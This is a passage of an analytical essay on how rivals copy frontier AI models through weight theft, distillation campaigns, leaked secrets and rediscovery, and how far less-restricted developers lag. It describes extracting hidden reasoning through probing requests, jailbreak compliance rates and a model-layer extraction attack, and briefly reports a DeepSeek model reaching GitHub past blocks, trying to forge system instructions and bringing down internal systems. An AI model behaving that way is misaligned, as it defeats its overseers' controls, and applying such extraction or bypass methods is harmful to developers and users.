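If the law required companies to report thefts, a lack of reported thefts would be stronger evidence that none had happened. California's SB 53 requires companies to report a theft only when someone is hurt, but under Anthropic's June policy proposal (2026), any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights would count as a critical safety incident. In the earlier example, if every theft that a company noticed became public, the lack of cases would lower the estimate from 50% to 33%. If companies also noticed nine thefts in ten, it would fall to 9%. Reporting rules therefore need good detection too. A confidential report to a regulator would inform the government but not the public.

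Named assessors could publish each company's security level and the kinds of measures it lacks, and show the details only to people with clearance. This would be better evidence than two anonymous sources. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, already supports giving independent evaluators access to companies' internal systems to check how well their safeguards work. The auditors under the White House accord could also do this if the signatories extended the accord to cover theft.

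The most direct test would be a staged theft. A company could store a worthless file as large as its real weights, protect it in the same way, and invite a government hacking team to take it. The team would also need permission to approach employees and suppliers, as real spies would. A single success would show that the defences can fail, but failures would prove less. If ten independent attempts all failed, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26%, and after thirty failures it could be almost 10% (both at 95% confidence). The hackers might also hold back their best methods to avoid revealing them to the company, whereas a determined foreign government would save its best methods for a target like this.

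## How much can a rival copy without taking the weights?

A rival that cannot break into a developer's network can usually still open an account, and it needs little more than that to distil the developer's model, which means training its own model on the answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Their terms of service forbid customers from doing this to build a competing product, but the defences that protect the weights don't prevent a customer from collecting answers.

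### From collected answers to a trained student

The copier writes questions that exercise the ability it wants, such as repairing faulty programs, and sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher. It collects the answers and discards the bad ones. It can test a repaired program by running it, check a sum against the known result, and have another model grade the answers for most other tasks. It then trains its own model, called the student, to predict the remaining answers one token at a time, just as a model learns from ordinary text.

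Filtering out wrong answers can make the training set more accurate than the teacher. If the teacher solves a problem 60% of the time and the copier asks four times, there is a 97% chance that at least one answer is correct and can be kept. This is one reason a student model occasionally outperforms its teacher.

In its original, narrower sense, distillation meant training a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model gave to every possible next token, which contain far more information than the one token chosen. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that customers of commercial models cannot do this because the services don't reveal the necessary information. They have to train their models on the text alone.

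The most valuable text is the model's reasoning. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) defines a reasoning trace as a series of intermediate steps followed by a final answer. If the answer to a mathematical problem is 42, a student model trained only on that number gets no hint of how to reach it, whereas a trace of 3,000 tokens shows it how to divide the problem, try a method and notice a mistake. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, report that students trained on traces do substantially better than those trained only on final answers. Commercial services therefore typically hide the trace and show a short summary.

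Even with full traces, imitation is a poor way to learn long tasks. A student that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 50-step task without error 61% of the time, but at 95% per step this falls to 8%. The teacher's transcripts also seldom show how to recover from mistakes that only the student makes. The student has to learn this by attempting tasks itself and getting rewarded for success, a method called reinforcement learning. Lambert points out that generating these attempts takes most of the computing power in reinforcement learning, and that another company's model cannot generate them for the student.

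### What experiments show about the student

In an early experiment in 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained small open models to imitate ChatGPT using its answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But more careful tests showed that on tasks the copied answers did not cover well, the models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, having learned its confident style but not its knowledge.

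Training on reasoning traces has produced much better results. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained a model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them traces from its much larger R1. The student scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead gave the same base model extensive reinforcement learning, it scored 47%. Distillation closed nearly four-fifths of the gap between that score and R1's. But this was the best case for a copier, since DeepSeek owned the teacher and could see all its reasoning. AIME also has only 30 questions a year, and a high score doesn't show that the student could match R1 in other subjects.

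A few examples can be enough when the student already has most of the knowledge it needs. Also in 2025, a team led by Niklas Muennighoff at Stanford University trained a model of the same size on 1,000 problems with reasoning from a Google model. Its score on AIME rose from 8 to 15 questions out of 30. The model probably learned to make better use of the mathematics it already knew, since a thousand examples can hardly have taught it much that was new. A rival therefore has the most to gain from distillation if it already has a strong base model, and otherwise has to build one first.

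### What happens to the safeguards

A copier that trains a student model on a teacher model's answers does not copy the teacher's filters and identity checks, because those are part of the service around the model. The student could learn the teacher's trained refusals, but only if the copier keeps examples of them, and a copier that wants working programs has no reason to. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up a teacher's preferences even from seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. The effect did not appear when the student and teacher had different base models, which is usually the case when the copier is a rival company.

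In February 2026, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* said distilled models were unlikely to retain Anthropic's safeguards. By September, the company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) said outright that the safeguards do not transfer. Anthropic also found that a model trained on copied exchanges could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects, because better general reasoning helps across subjects. If so, a developer cannot keep such abilities from a copier just by refusing dangerous questions. Anthropic gives no figures for this finding, and it has an interest in the result because it wants governments to act against distillation.

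A copier can also add limits of its own. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude write inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and Communist Party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to avoid those subjects. The student model has whatever restrictions the copier chooses, which may have little to do with safety.

### The campaigns against Claude

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the companies used resellers that run large networks of such accounts. One network had more than 20,000 at once. Anthropic identified the companies from technical records and, in DeepSeek's case, traced the activity to particular researchers. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic released a new model, and MiniMax redirected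 nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The September account adds four companies and much larger numbers.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No new count |
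| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count; it bought transcripts from data vendors |

The later figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total, though some of that increase may reflect better detection. Not every exchange became training data, because the companies also had Claude grade answers, clean data and write software for their research. That help speeds up a rival even if the rival never trains on the results.

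Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own models' work. The customers supplied realistic questions for free, and Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. One customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted surveillance footage of a man in Chengdu for analysis. Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers was meant to exclude such users, but this one reached Claude anyway, apparently thinking it was a Chinese model.

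These campaigns are hard to detect by examining one account at a time. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or about six requests per account per day, fewer than many honest customers send. Anthropic has to look for accounts that resemble each other, send repetitive questions or share payment methods.

Other American developers report similar attempts. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Lawfare mentions an attack on Google's Gemini involving 100,000 queries. All these claims come from the companies that complain of being copied, and outsiders cannot check them.

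### Testing the American advisory

In September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI endorsed the accusation and took it further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and think the Chinese government probably knew. Five of the six companies also appear in Anthropic's accounts, which supports the claim that the campaigns happened, though the agencies may have relied partly on the same evidence.

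The claim about DeepSeek has a problem with dates. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Nine of the twelve came out after both releases, including Claude 3.7 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also came out after the period the agencies give.

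DeepSeek kept updating both models, so the list could be right about later versions. It released an improved R1 in May 2025 and new versions of V3 until December. Claude 3.7 could have contributed to the May R1, but GPT-5 could only have contributed to the later versions of V3. Of the models on the list, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a smaller model that the agencies name imprecisely could have helped train the original R1, which surprised Washington in January 2025.

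They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data. The figure is incomplete, and DeepSeek's technical report had already said that it excluded earlier research and experiments. But at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, even 100 billion tokens of copied data would cost only $1 million. The much larger omission is the amount an American company spent developing the teacher model.

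The agencies also claim that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, as a White House official had alleged in July. This claim has a similar problem, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, so Moonshot could have used such data only near the end of training. For this reason, Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3, although it could help later models.

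The claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy is an inference from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But a company may put great effort into something that helps only a little, especially if it is cheap. The agencies also report that distillation makes development significantly faster and less expensive, but they do not estimate by how much. The advisory is good evidence that several Chinese companies copied a great deal, but it only weakly supports the claim that they could not have built their models without doing so.

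China denies the accusation. When Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a similar charge in an April memo, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. In a memo on the controversy, Fudan University (2026) interprets it as an American effort to keep access to frontier AI, and the competition around it, aligned with American interests. This may fairly describe American motives, but it does not address the evidence about fraudulent accounts.

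DeepSeek said in documents published with a September 2025 paper in *Nature* that the original R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train R1's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model might have learned from them indirectly. Almost any developer that trains on recent web pages copies its rivals a little in this way.

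### How much the copying helps

Lambert tried to judge the February campaigns by their size. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. The corresponding training set for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens, and he thought a set ten times larger would be reasonable. Those two companies therefore had enough to improve their models meaningfully. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible.

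The September figures weaken that dismissal, because DeepSeek made 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. On Lambert's assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. His objection that DeepSeek had too little data no longer applies, but the amount of data does not show how useful it was. He notes that researchers have often found that training on a particular teacher model's answers unexpectedly makes the student model worse.

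In his later article, Lambert describes distillation as most useful at the start of work in a new field. Copied examples show the student model roughly what good work looks like, and it then improves through a long process of filtering, further data generation and reinforcement learning. He thinks the benefit is shrinking because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final ability. The strongest model is also often not the best teacher, and good open-weight models can increasingly fill that role. Lambert builds open models, so he has reasons to play down distillation, but other researchers can test the mechanism he gives.

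Kevin Xu offered a different explanation in June 2026, in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*. He argued that independent companies such as Moonshot copy because they lack good data, whereas a laboratory inside a big technology company can use data from the parent's other businesses. He therefore expected the big companies to need distillation much less, though he allowed that they might do it undetected. Three months later, Anthropic named Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, as the source of the biggest distillation campaign it had measured. Alibaba may have needed distillation less than Moonshot did, but it evidently still used it.

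According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios wrote in a White House memo that foreign companies cannot reproduce the full capabilities of American models through distillation, but can sell something similar for less. By 80,000 Hours' estimates, Chinese models are six or seven months closer to the leading models than their developers' shortage of chips would suggest. Distillation can explain only part of that difference, because published research and open models must also contribute.

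A rival also can't distil a model until it can get the model's answers. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not open to the public. A developer that keeps its best model to itself for six months therefore delays distillation by that long. This protects its lead better than any filter on the model's answers, but the developer can't earn money from customers by selling access to the model in the meantime.

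### Hidden reasoning

Developers' main defence is to make the answers less useful for training. Anthropic has summarised its models' reasoning by default since Claude Opus 4. For Fable 5, it also added a smaller model that rewrites, as shorter paraphrases, the remarks the main model makes between actions during a long task, such as its reason for opening a file.

Anthropic tested the two measures by training base models on transcripts from its real service and measuring how much they improved. According to ai.rud.is, the measures clearly reduced the gains in programming and hacking tasks, but results in biology were mixed. This is unfortunate because biology is one of the subjects in which Anthropic most wants to keep copiers from gaining ability. One possible reason for the mixed results is that a biology answer is useful mainly for its facts, which remain after paraphrasing, but the published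 account doesn't give enough evidence to tell.

A copier who tries to defeat the measures might also do better than these tests suggest, and Anthropic described the measures as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate bypass. Zhang and colleagues found that student models can learn much better reasoning from a commercial model even when it hides its reasoning traces, because the visible answers and summaries are enough to work from. Copiers have also tried to recover the hidden traces. Anthropic caught one company testing more than 12,000 requests to see which would make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the few that worked in a larger campaign. In October 2026, the security firm Xint reported that a flaw in an OpenAI feature had let its researchers move reasoning traces between models (Townsend, 2026, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*).

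Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and produces a real improvement in programming, hacking or biology. At its peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, Alibaba's operation could have collected 10,000 exchanges in about five minutes. Even if each transcript contained ten exchanges, collecting 10,000 transcripts would have taken less than an hour. Blocking accounts after the fact is too slow against a large campaign, which is why developers want to make the answers less useful to copiers.

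Hiding a model's reasoning also affects honest users. thezvi observes that they see an impoverished version of what the model is doing. Hidden reasoning makes it harder for a programmer to find out why an AI system deleted the wrong file, and for a safety researcher outside the company to see whether the model had considered deceiving someone.

### Altered answers and shared warnings

The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. If the copier does not notice, it will train on bad data and may not find out until it tests the finished model. But developers can mistake honest customers for copiers. Suppose one account in a thousand belongs to a copier, and a detector catches 95% of copiers but also flags 1% of honest accounts. Out of a million accounts, it will flag 950 copiers and 9,990 honest customers. More than nine in ten of the accounts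 that unknowingly get worse answers will therefore belong to honest customers.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it included a hidden safeguard that weakened the model's help with developing competing models. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and its statement that measures against distillation, by contrast, would be visible. Critics objected that researchers might unknowingly evaluate a degraded model. Goargula AI News (2026) reports that Anthropic soon apologised and began openly passing such requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, though it describes the trigger as suspected distillation. Three months later, the agencies recommended that the whole industry adopt the kind of secrecy Anthropic had given up.

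A visible refusal can also prevent copying. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up because Anthropic's safeguards against cyber misuse kept disrupting the attempt. Its employees then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. A developer's protection against copying in a given field therefore depends on the least protected model of similar ability, which may be one of its own older models.

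Developers have good reason to warn each other about copiers. A company that bans a network of accounts can tell its competitors and the cloud providers which ones to look for. Anthropic found some accounts that had carried requests for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so one warning may expose several copiers. The White House has promised to share what it knows about foreign campaigns and to help companies coordinate, according to ASIS International. Looking for copiers also means more surveillance of ordinary customers. Anthropic now requires some accounts to verify their identity. It is also moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to spot misuse spread over many requests, although some customers had chosen its service because it kept no data.

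These measures probably won't end distillation. Lambert thinks that it would be almost impossible to stop while developers sell access to their best models, and that restricting chips would have far more effect. Developers can make copying slower and more expensive, but a determined copier needs only a small fraction of the answers that honest customers receive every day.

### Recovering part of a model directly

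In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final-layer weights of two small OpenAI models through an ordinary account for less than $20. The services at the time let customers see some of the probabilities behind each answer, and the team used them to calculate the weights of the layer that had produced them. The team also measured the width of the final layer of a larger model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost under $2,000.

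The final layer is only a small part of a model. In a model with 100 billion weights, an internal width of 10,000 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would hold a billion weights, or 1% of the total. The researchers warned the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it much more expensive. No public work seems to have extended the method to a complete frontier model. The attack has left developers more careful about revealing probabilities, which also makes distillation in the original sense harder.

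### Secrets that employees carry

A rival can learn what a model can do by studying its answers, but they reveal little about how the developer trained it. To learn that, the rival needs algorithmic secrets, which usually come from an employee.

The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Starting in May 2022, he copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account, mostly about the chips, networks and software in Google's AI data centres. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. Google did not discover the copying until December 2023. Prosecutors charged him in 2024, and in January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Each espionage count carries a maximum of 15 years in prison and each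 trade-secret count ten.

The case shows how long one insider can go unnoticed at a company with excellent security staff, but not how useful the files were to a rival, because prosecutors did not have to prove that the files had improved any Chinese model. Most of the files also concerned the infrastructure for training models, which is of limited use to a company that cannot buy the chips. A few well-chosen documents could in theory eliminate a two-year lead, but this is not known to have happened in any public case.

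Disputes between American laboratories are harder to judge. In September 2025, xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI employees to obtain source code and other secrets. In February 2026, a federal judge dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to file a new one. She found that xAI had described what departing employees did but had not alleged misconduct by OpenAI itself. Hiring a competitor's engineer is legal, and California does not enforce contracts that forbid an employee to join a rival.

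The law protects files and specific secrets, but it lets people use their general skill and experience in a new job. An engineer who remembers that a certain method failed can save a new employer months of work without taking a document or describing the method. The former employer could hardly prove this in court.

Most movement of researchers between laboratories probably favours the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that the laboratories with the most computing power can pay the most and often hire researchers away from others. Even after adjusting for the cost of living, early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A less restricted developer can still hire people from a careful one, but it usually has to persuade them to accept less money or fewer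 chips.

### Finding the same idea twice

A rival may also work out an unpublished method for itself. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first widely known model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI hid the model's reasoning and did not publish its method. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which had comparable results, and described its method. Mark Chen, a senior researcher at OpenAI, acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

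OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of copying its models' outputs. That may be true, but DeepSeek's method also works without another model to copy. An early version of R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples. Within days of R1's release, researchers at Berkeley reproduced the effect in a small model that learned to solve number puzzles, using about $30 worth of computing.

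OpenAI gave its rivals a large hint by selling o1. They learned that training a model to think for longer was worthwhile, so they could stop spending effort on less promising ideas. If five rivals each have a 5% chance per month of finding a method, there is a 79% chance that at least one will find it within six months. If the rivals learn where to look from a product on sale, and this raises each one's monthly chance to 10%, the probability rises to 96%. A developer can therefore keep a method secret for longer by using it only in internal models, which also helps protect those models from distillation.

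Rediscovery is easier for laboratories with more chips, because researchers have to test many ideas to find a good one, and large tests need a lot of computing power. Epoch AI notes that many of the most notable advances, including reasoning models, came from organisations with the most computing power. A laboratory with few chips can repeat a discovery more easily than it can make one, so it tends to follow the leaders even when it steals nothing from them.

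## How far behind are less restricted developers, and what do they leave out?

A careful developer's safety margin lasts until someone with fewer restrictions has a comparable model. Analysts can't directly measure how long that will take, so they measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, or how far Chinese models trail American ones. The two comparisons overlap because the strongest open-weight models have lately been Chinese. Most estimates made in 2026 put the lag at four to eight months.

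### From test scores to months

The simplest method compares release dates. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) takes an open model and measures how long before its release a closed model first scored at least as well. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51 on an index of difficult tests, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model scored 60 by June, and the 3.4-month figure does not show how long an open model would need to reach that score.

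The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, which tests models for the American government, borrows a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty δ, and fits these numbers so that the model's chance of solving the task is

1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

CAISI scores AI models' ability in points, and every 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. In May 2026 it scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

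CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) applies the same method to a later model, and *Open-weight models* collects comparisons by the research group Epoch AI. The table shows their results alongside AISI's estimate for hacking.

| Source, all 2026 | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | Chinese and American models in five subjects | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May | Open and closed models on a general index | 4 months on average |
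| AISI, July | Open and closed models at hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months overall, 4 at hacking |
| Epoch AI, October | Open and closed models at hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The latest estimates are at the upper end of the range. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published around the start of December, puts China six to seven months behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the lag may grow to nine months as export controls and measures against distillation take effect.

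In contrast, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the state newspaper China Daily, reported that the best Chinese models were only about 3% behind, the smallest gap on record. The figure measures performance rather than time, and a few percentage points can matter a lot near the top of a test. For example, a model that fails 4% of the tasks makes four times as many mistakes as one that fails 1%.

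The same scores can give two different estimates of the lag. Epoch's four-month lag corresponded to a gap of 8 points on its index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace an open model would need nearly seven months to make up 8 points. One likely reason the estimates differ is that closed models improve in jumps. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153 that November. If an analyst matches an open model that scores 151 with Gemini 3 Pro, the lag comes out more than two months shorter than if closed models had improved steadily from GPT-5's level.

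### Why tests may flatter the followers

DeepSeek's own results showed V4 Pro level with American models only two months old. CAISI, which had committed to its tests in advance, found that it was eight months behind. V4 Pro nearly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on a public science test (90% to 91%) but trailed it on a programming test that CAISI keeps private (44% to 60%). A developer can train a model for a public test, deliberately or because the questions appear in its training text, but can hardly do so for a test it has never seen. CAISI works for a government with an interest in the result, but it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

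Z.ai's figures show its next model, GLM-5.3, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But two months later, Epoch AI placed the same model six to seven months behind at hacking overall.

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from how private tests are run. To keep their questions secret, testers often rent Chinese models from companies other than the developer, and a badly configured copy will do worse than the original.

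The gap between the models is also wider on long tasks than on short ones. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks but almost seven months behind in its simulated attacks on whole networks, although AISI has fewer of these simulations and trusts that result less. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, while the best American models averaged 28.5. NIST also reports that Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 41 attempts to exploit browser flaws, while the best models did so about 20 times. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspects that open models can do well on tests yet cope less well with unfamiliar work. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that view because it sells closed models, but the results on long tasks are consistent with it.

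These comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released. If an American developer uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, and its rivals release theirs immediately, its real lead is two months longer than it appears from public releases.

The tests may also underrate open models. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of them, whereas an attacker would. Open models are also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one full attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. Repeated attempts help if the model fails through bad luck, but not if it lacks a skill that the attack needs.

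How long the lead lasts depends partly on what the leading developers do. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work through distillation, published research or other means. The lead might therefore hardly shrink if American companies held back each new model for an extra six months. Nobody has tried this, and the estimate rests on guesses about how much each kind of copying helps. There is also no agreement on how large a lead would be enough for the United States to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington this question and getting no clear answer.

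### What "less restricted" means in practice

A developer may lack a published safety policy, testing before release, trained refusals or control of the weights. Few lack all four, and some American developers lack one.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, grades companies on their safety practices. In its AI Safety Index of December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, xAI, Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek a D, and Alibaba a D−. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 in July 2025 but didn't publish the model card, which includes its safety test results, until August. The grades depend heavily on the institute's view of what matters and on what companies disclose, so a company that tests its models carefully but publishes little will get a low grade.

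Chinese companies publish less. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, searched their 2026 technical papers for evidence of models misbehaving during training and tests. DeepSeek disclosed the most, reporting that its model had reached the code-sharing site GitHub even though DeepSeek had blocked other routes to it, tried to forge official system instructions, and brought down internal systems. MiniMax wrote nothing about whether its models had tried to leave their test environments. Many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policy.

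None of the papers reports harm to an outside organisation of the kind that OpenAI and Anthropic admitted last summer. That is weak evidence that none occurred, because Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. American federal law doesn't generally require public disclosure either, but the public first learned of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face from the victim. Colville thinks a Chinese victim would be less likely to speak out.

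Refusals are easier for outsiders to test. NIST (2025) reported that when testers used a common jailbreak (wording designed to get around refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. By July 2026, GLM-5.2 was refusing most openly malicious hacking requests, with or without a jailbreak. But CAISI found that it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to develop a working attack without stating a bad purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models. Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting offensive tasks.

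CAISI tested the American models with their usual filters. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may use in its online service. This doesn't fairly compare how careful the companies are, but it is the right test of what an attacker can get, since anyone with enough computers can also run GLM-5.2 without those filters. The American safeguards are far from perfect too. According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), skilled attackers could get past models' safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts.

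Chinese and American companies differ most in which models' weights they publish. American companies usually publish those of weaker models. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it released GPT-5 as a closed model. Epoch AI scores them at 141 and 150, a difference of about eight months at the recent rate of progress. 80,000 Hours notes that most Chinese companies have published their best models. American policy barely addresses this. The White House's voluntary scheme for examining frontier models reportedly does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

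### China's new restrictions

Several Chinese companies became more careful in autumn 2026. Ding and Anderson reported in November that Alibaba had launched the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai had already taken some precautions in August, when it gave selected security firms early access to GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. But it published the weights before the end of the month, so the head start lasted a few weeks at most.

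The Chinese government is moving in the same direction. In October, its Ministry of Commerce proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft might also restrict overseas use of language models that officials consider "world-leading".

Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, gives safety as the reason. He expects models' hacking abilities, and soon their biological ones, to reach the point where people could do real harm with them. Charles Li, of the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, thinks Beijing increasingly sees hacking ability as a strategic asset to keep at home. Companies also have a commercial motive, because they earn little from a model that anyone can download for free. Epoch's records show that Alibaba was offering Qwen3-Max only through its own service in September 2025, a year before the draft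 ban, so fear of misuse or of the government can't be the whole explanation.

Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published its weights, and they can test whether a published model is worse at hacking than its predecessor. If it is, it is harder to tell whether the company left the knowledge out of the training text or only trained the model to refuse, which is much easier to undo. They also can't see whether Tencent or Alibaba keeps a fuller version for Chinese customers or for the state, which an export ban would not forbid. The ban would hinder criminals abroad, but not hackers who work for the Chinese government, who are behind much of the recorded misuse.

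### Recorded misuse

In October 2026, the American security company CrowdStrike said that a group it calls Vapor Panda, which it links to China, had begun using AI agents. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that in 11 days the group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries and American defence and semiconductor companies, in at least 14 countries. The group used ARTEX, a freely available program that lets a language model plan and carry out an intrusion, and mostly ran it with DeepSeek.

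CrowdStrike confirmed break-ins at nine of the organisations, fewer than one in twenty. A person chose the targets and gave instructions at important moments, and the techniques were familiar. To attack a Greek government body, the operator gave the agents keys from a 2022 file, and nobody seems to have changed those keys since. AI extended the group's reach but did not obviously give it new skills. The AI was also cheap to use. In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, which would cost between $20 and $2,400 at V4 Pro's advertised prices, depending on how much of the text was repeated.

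Criminals as well as states use ARTEX. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that CrowdStrike traced attacks on South Korean financial institutions to what was probably one person in China, and that Google has seen extortion gangs use ARTEX since late August. The program's author withdrew it in October because of the misuse, but copies still circulate.

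NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports TeamT5's finding that hackers linked to the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine work to AI. The timing does not prove that AI caused the increase. The firm says these hackers like DeepSeek because it has weak safeguards and is cheap to run. It had seen no attacks using the more capable Kimi K3, which it thinks is too expensive for them. For this kind of misuse, the quality of the cheapest adequate model seems to matter more than how far less restricted developers' best models lag behind the frontier.

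Hackers have used restricted models too. A company that sells hacking tools consulted ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank, and another group used Anthropic's Claude Code inside a Taiwanese company's network. OpenAI and Anthropic can close such users' accounts. If Vapor Panda was using DeepSeek's own online service, DeepSeek could have done the same, but nobody can cut off a group that runs a downloaded copy.

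More capable open models could make such attacks worse. In October, researchers at Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model used them to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. The precautions Z.ai took in August had not removed that ability.

### What survives once the weights are public

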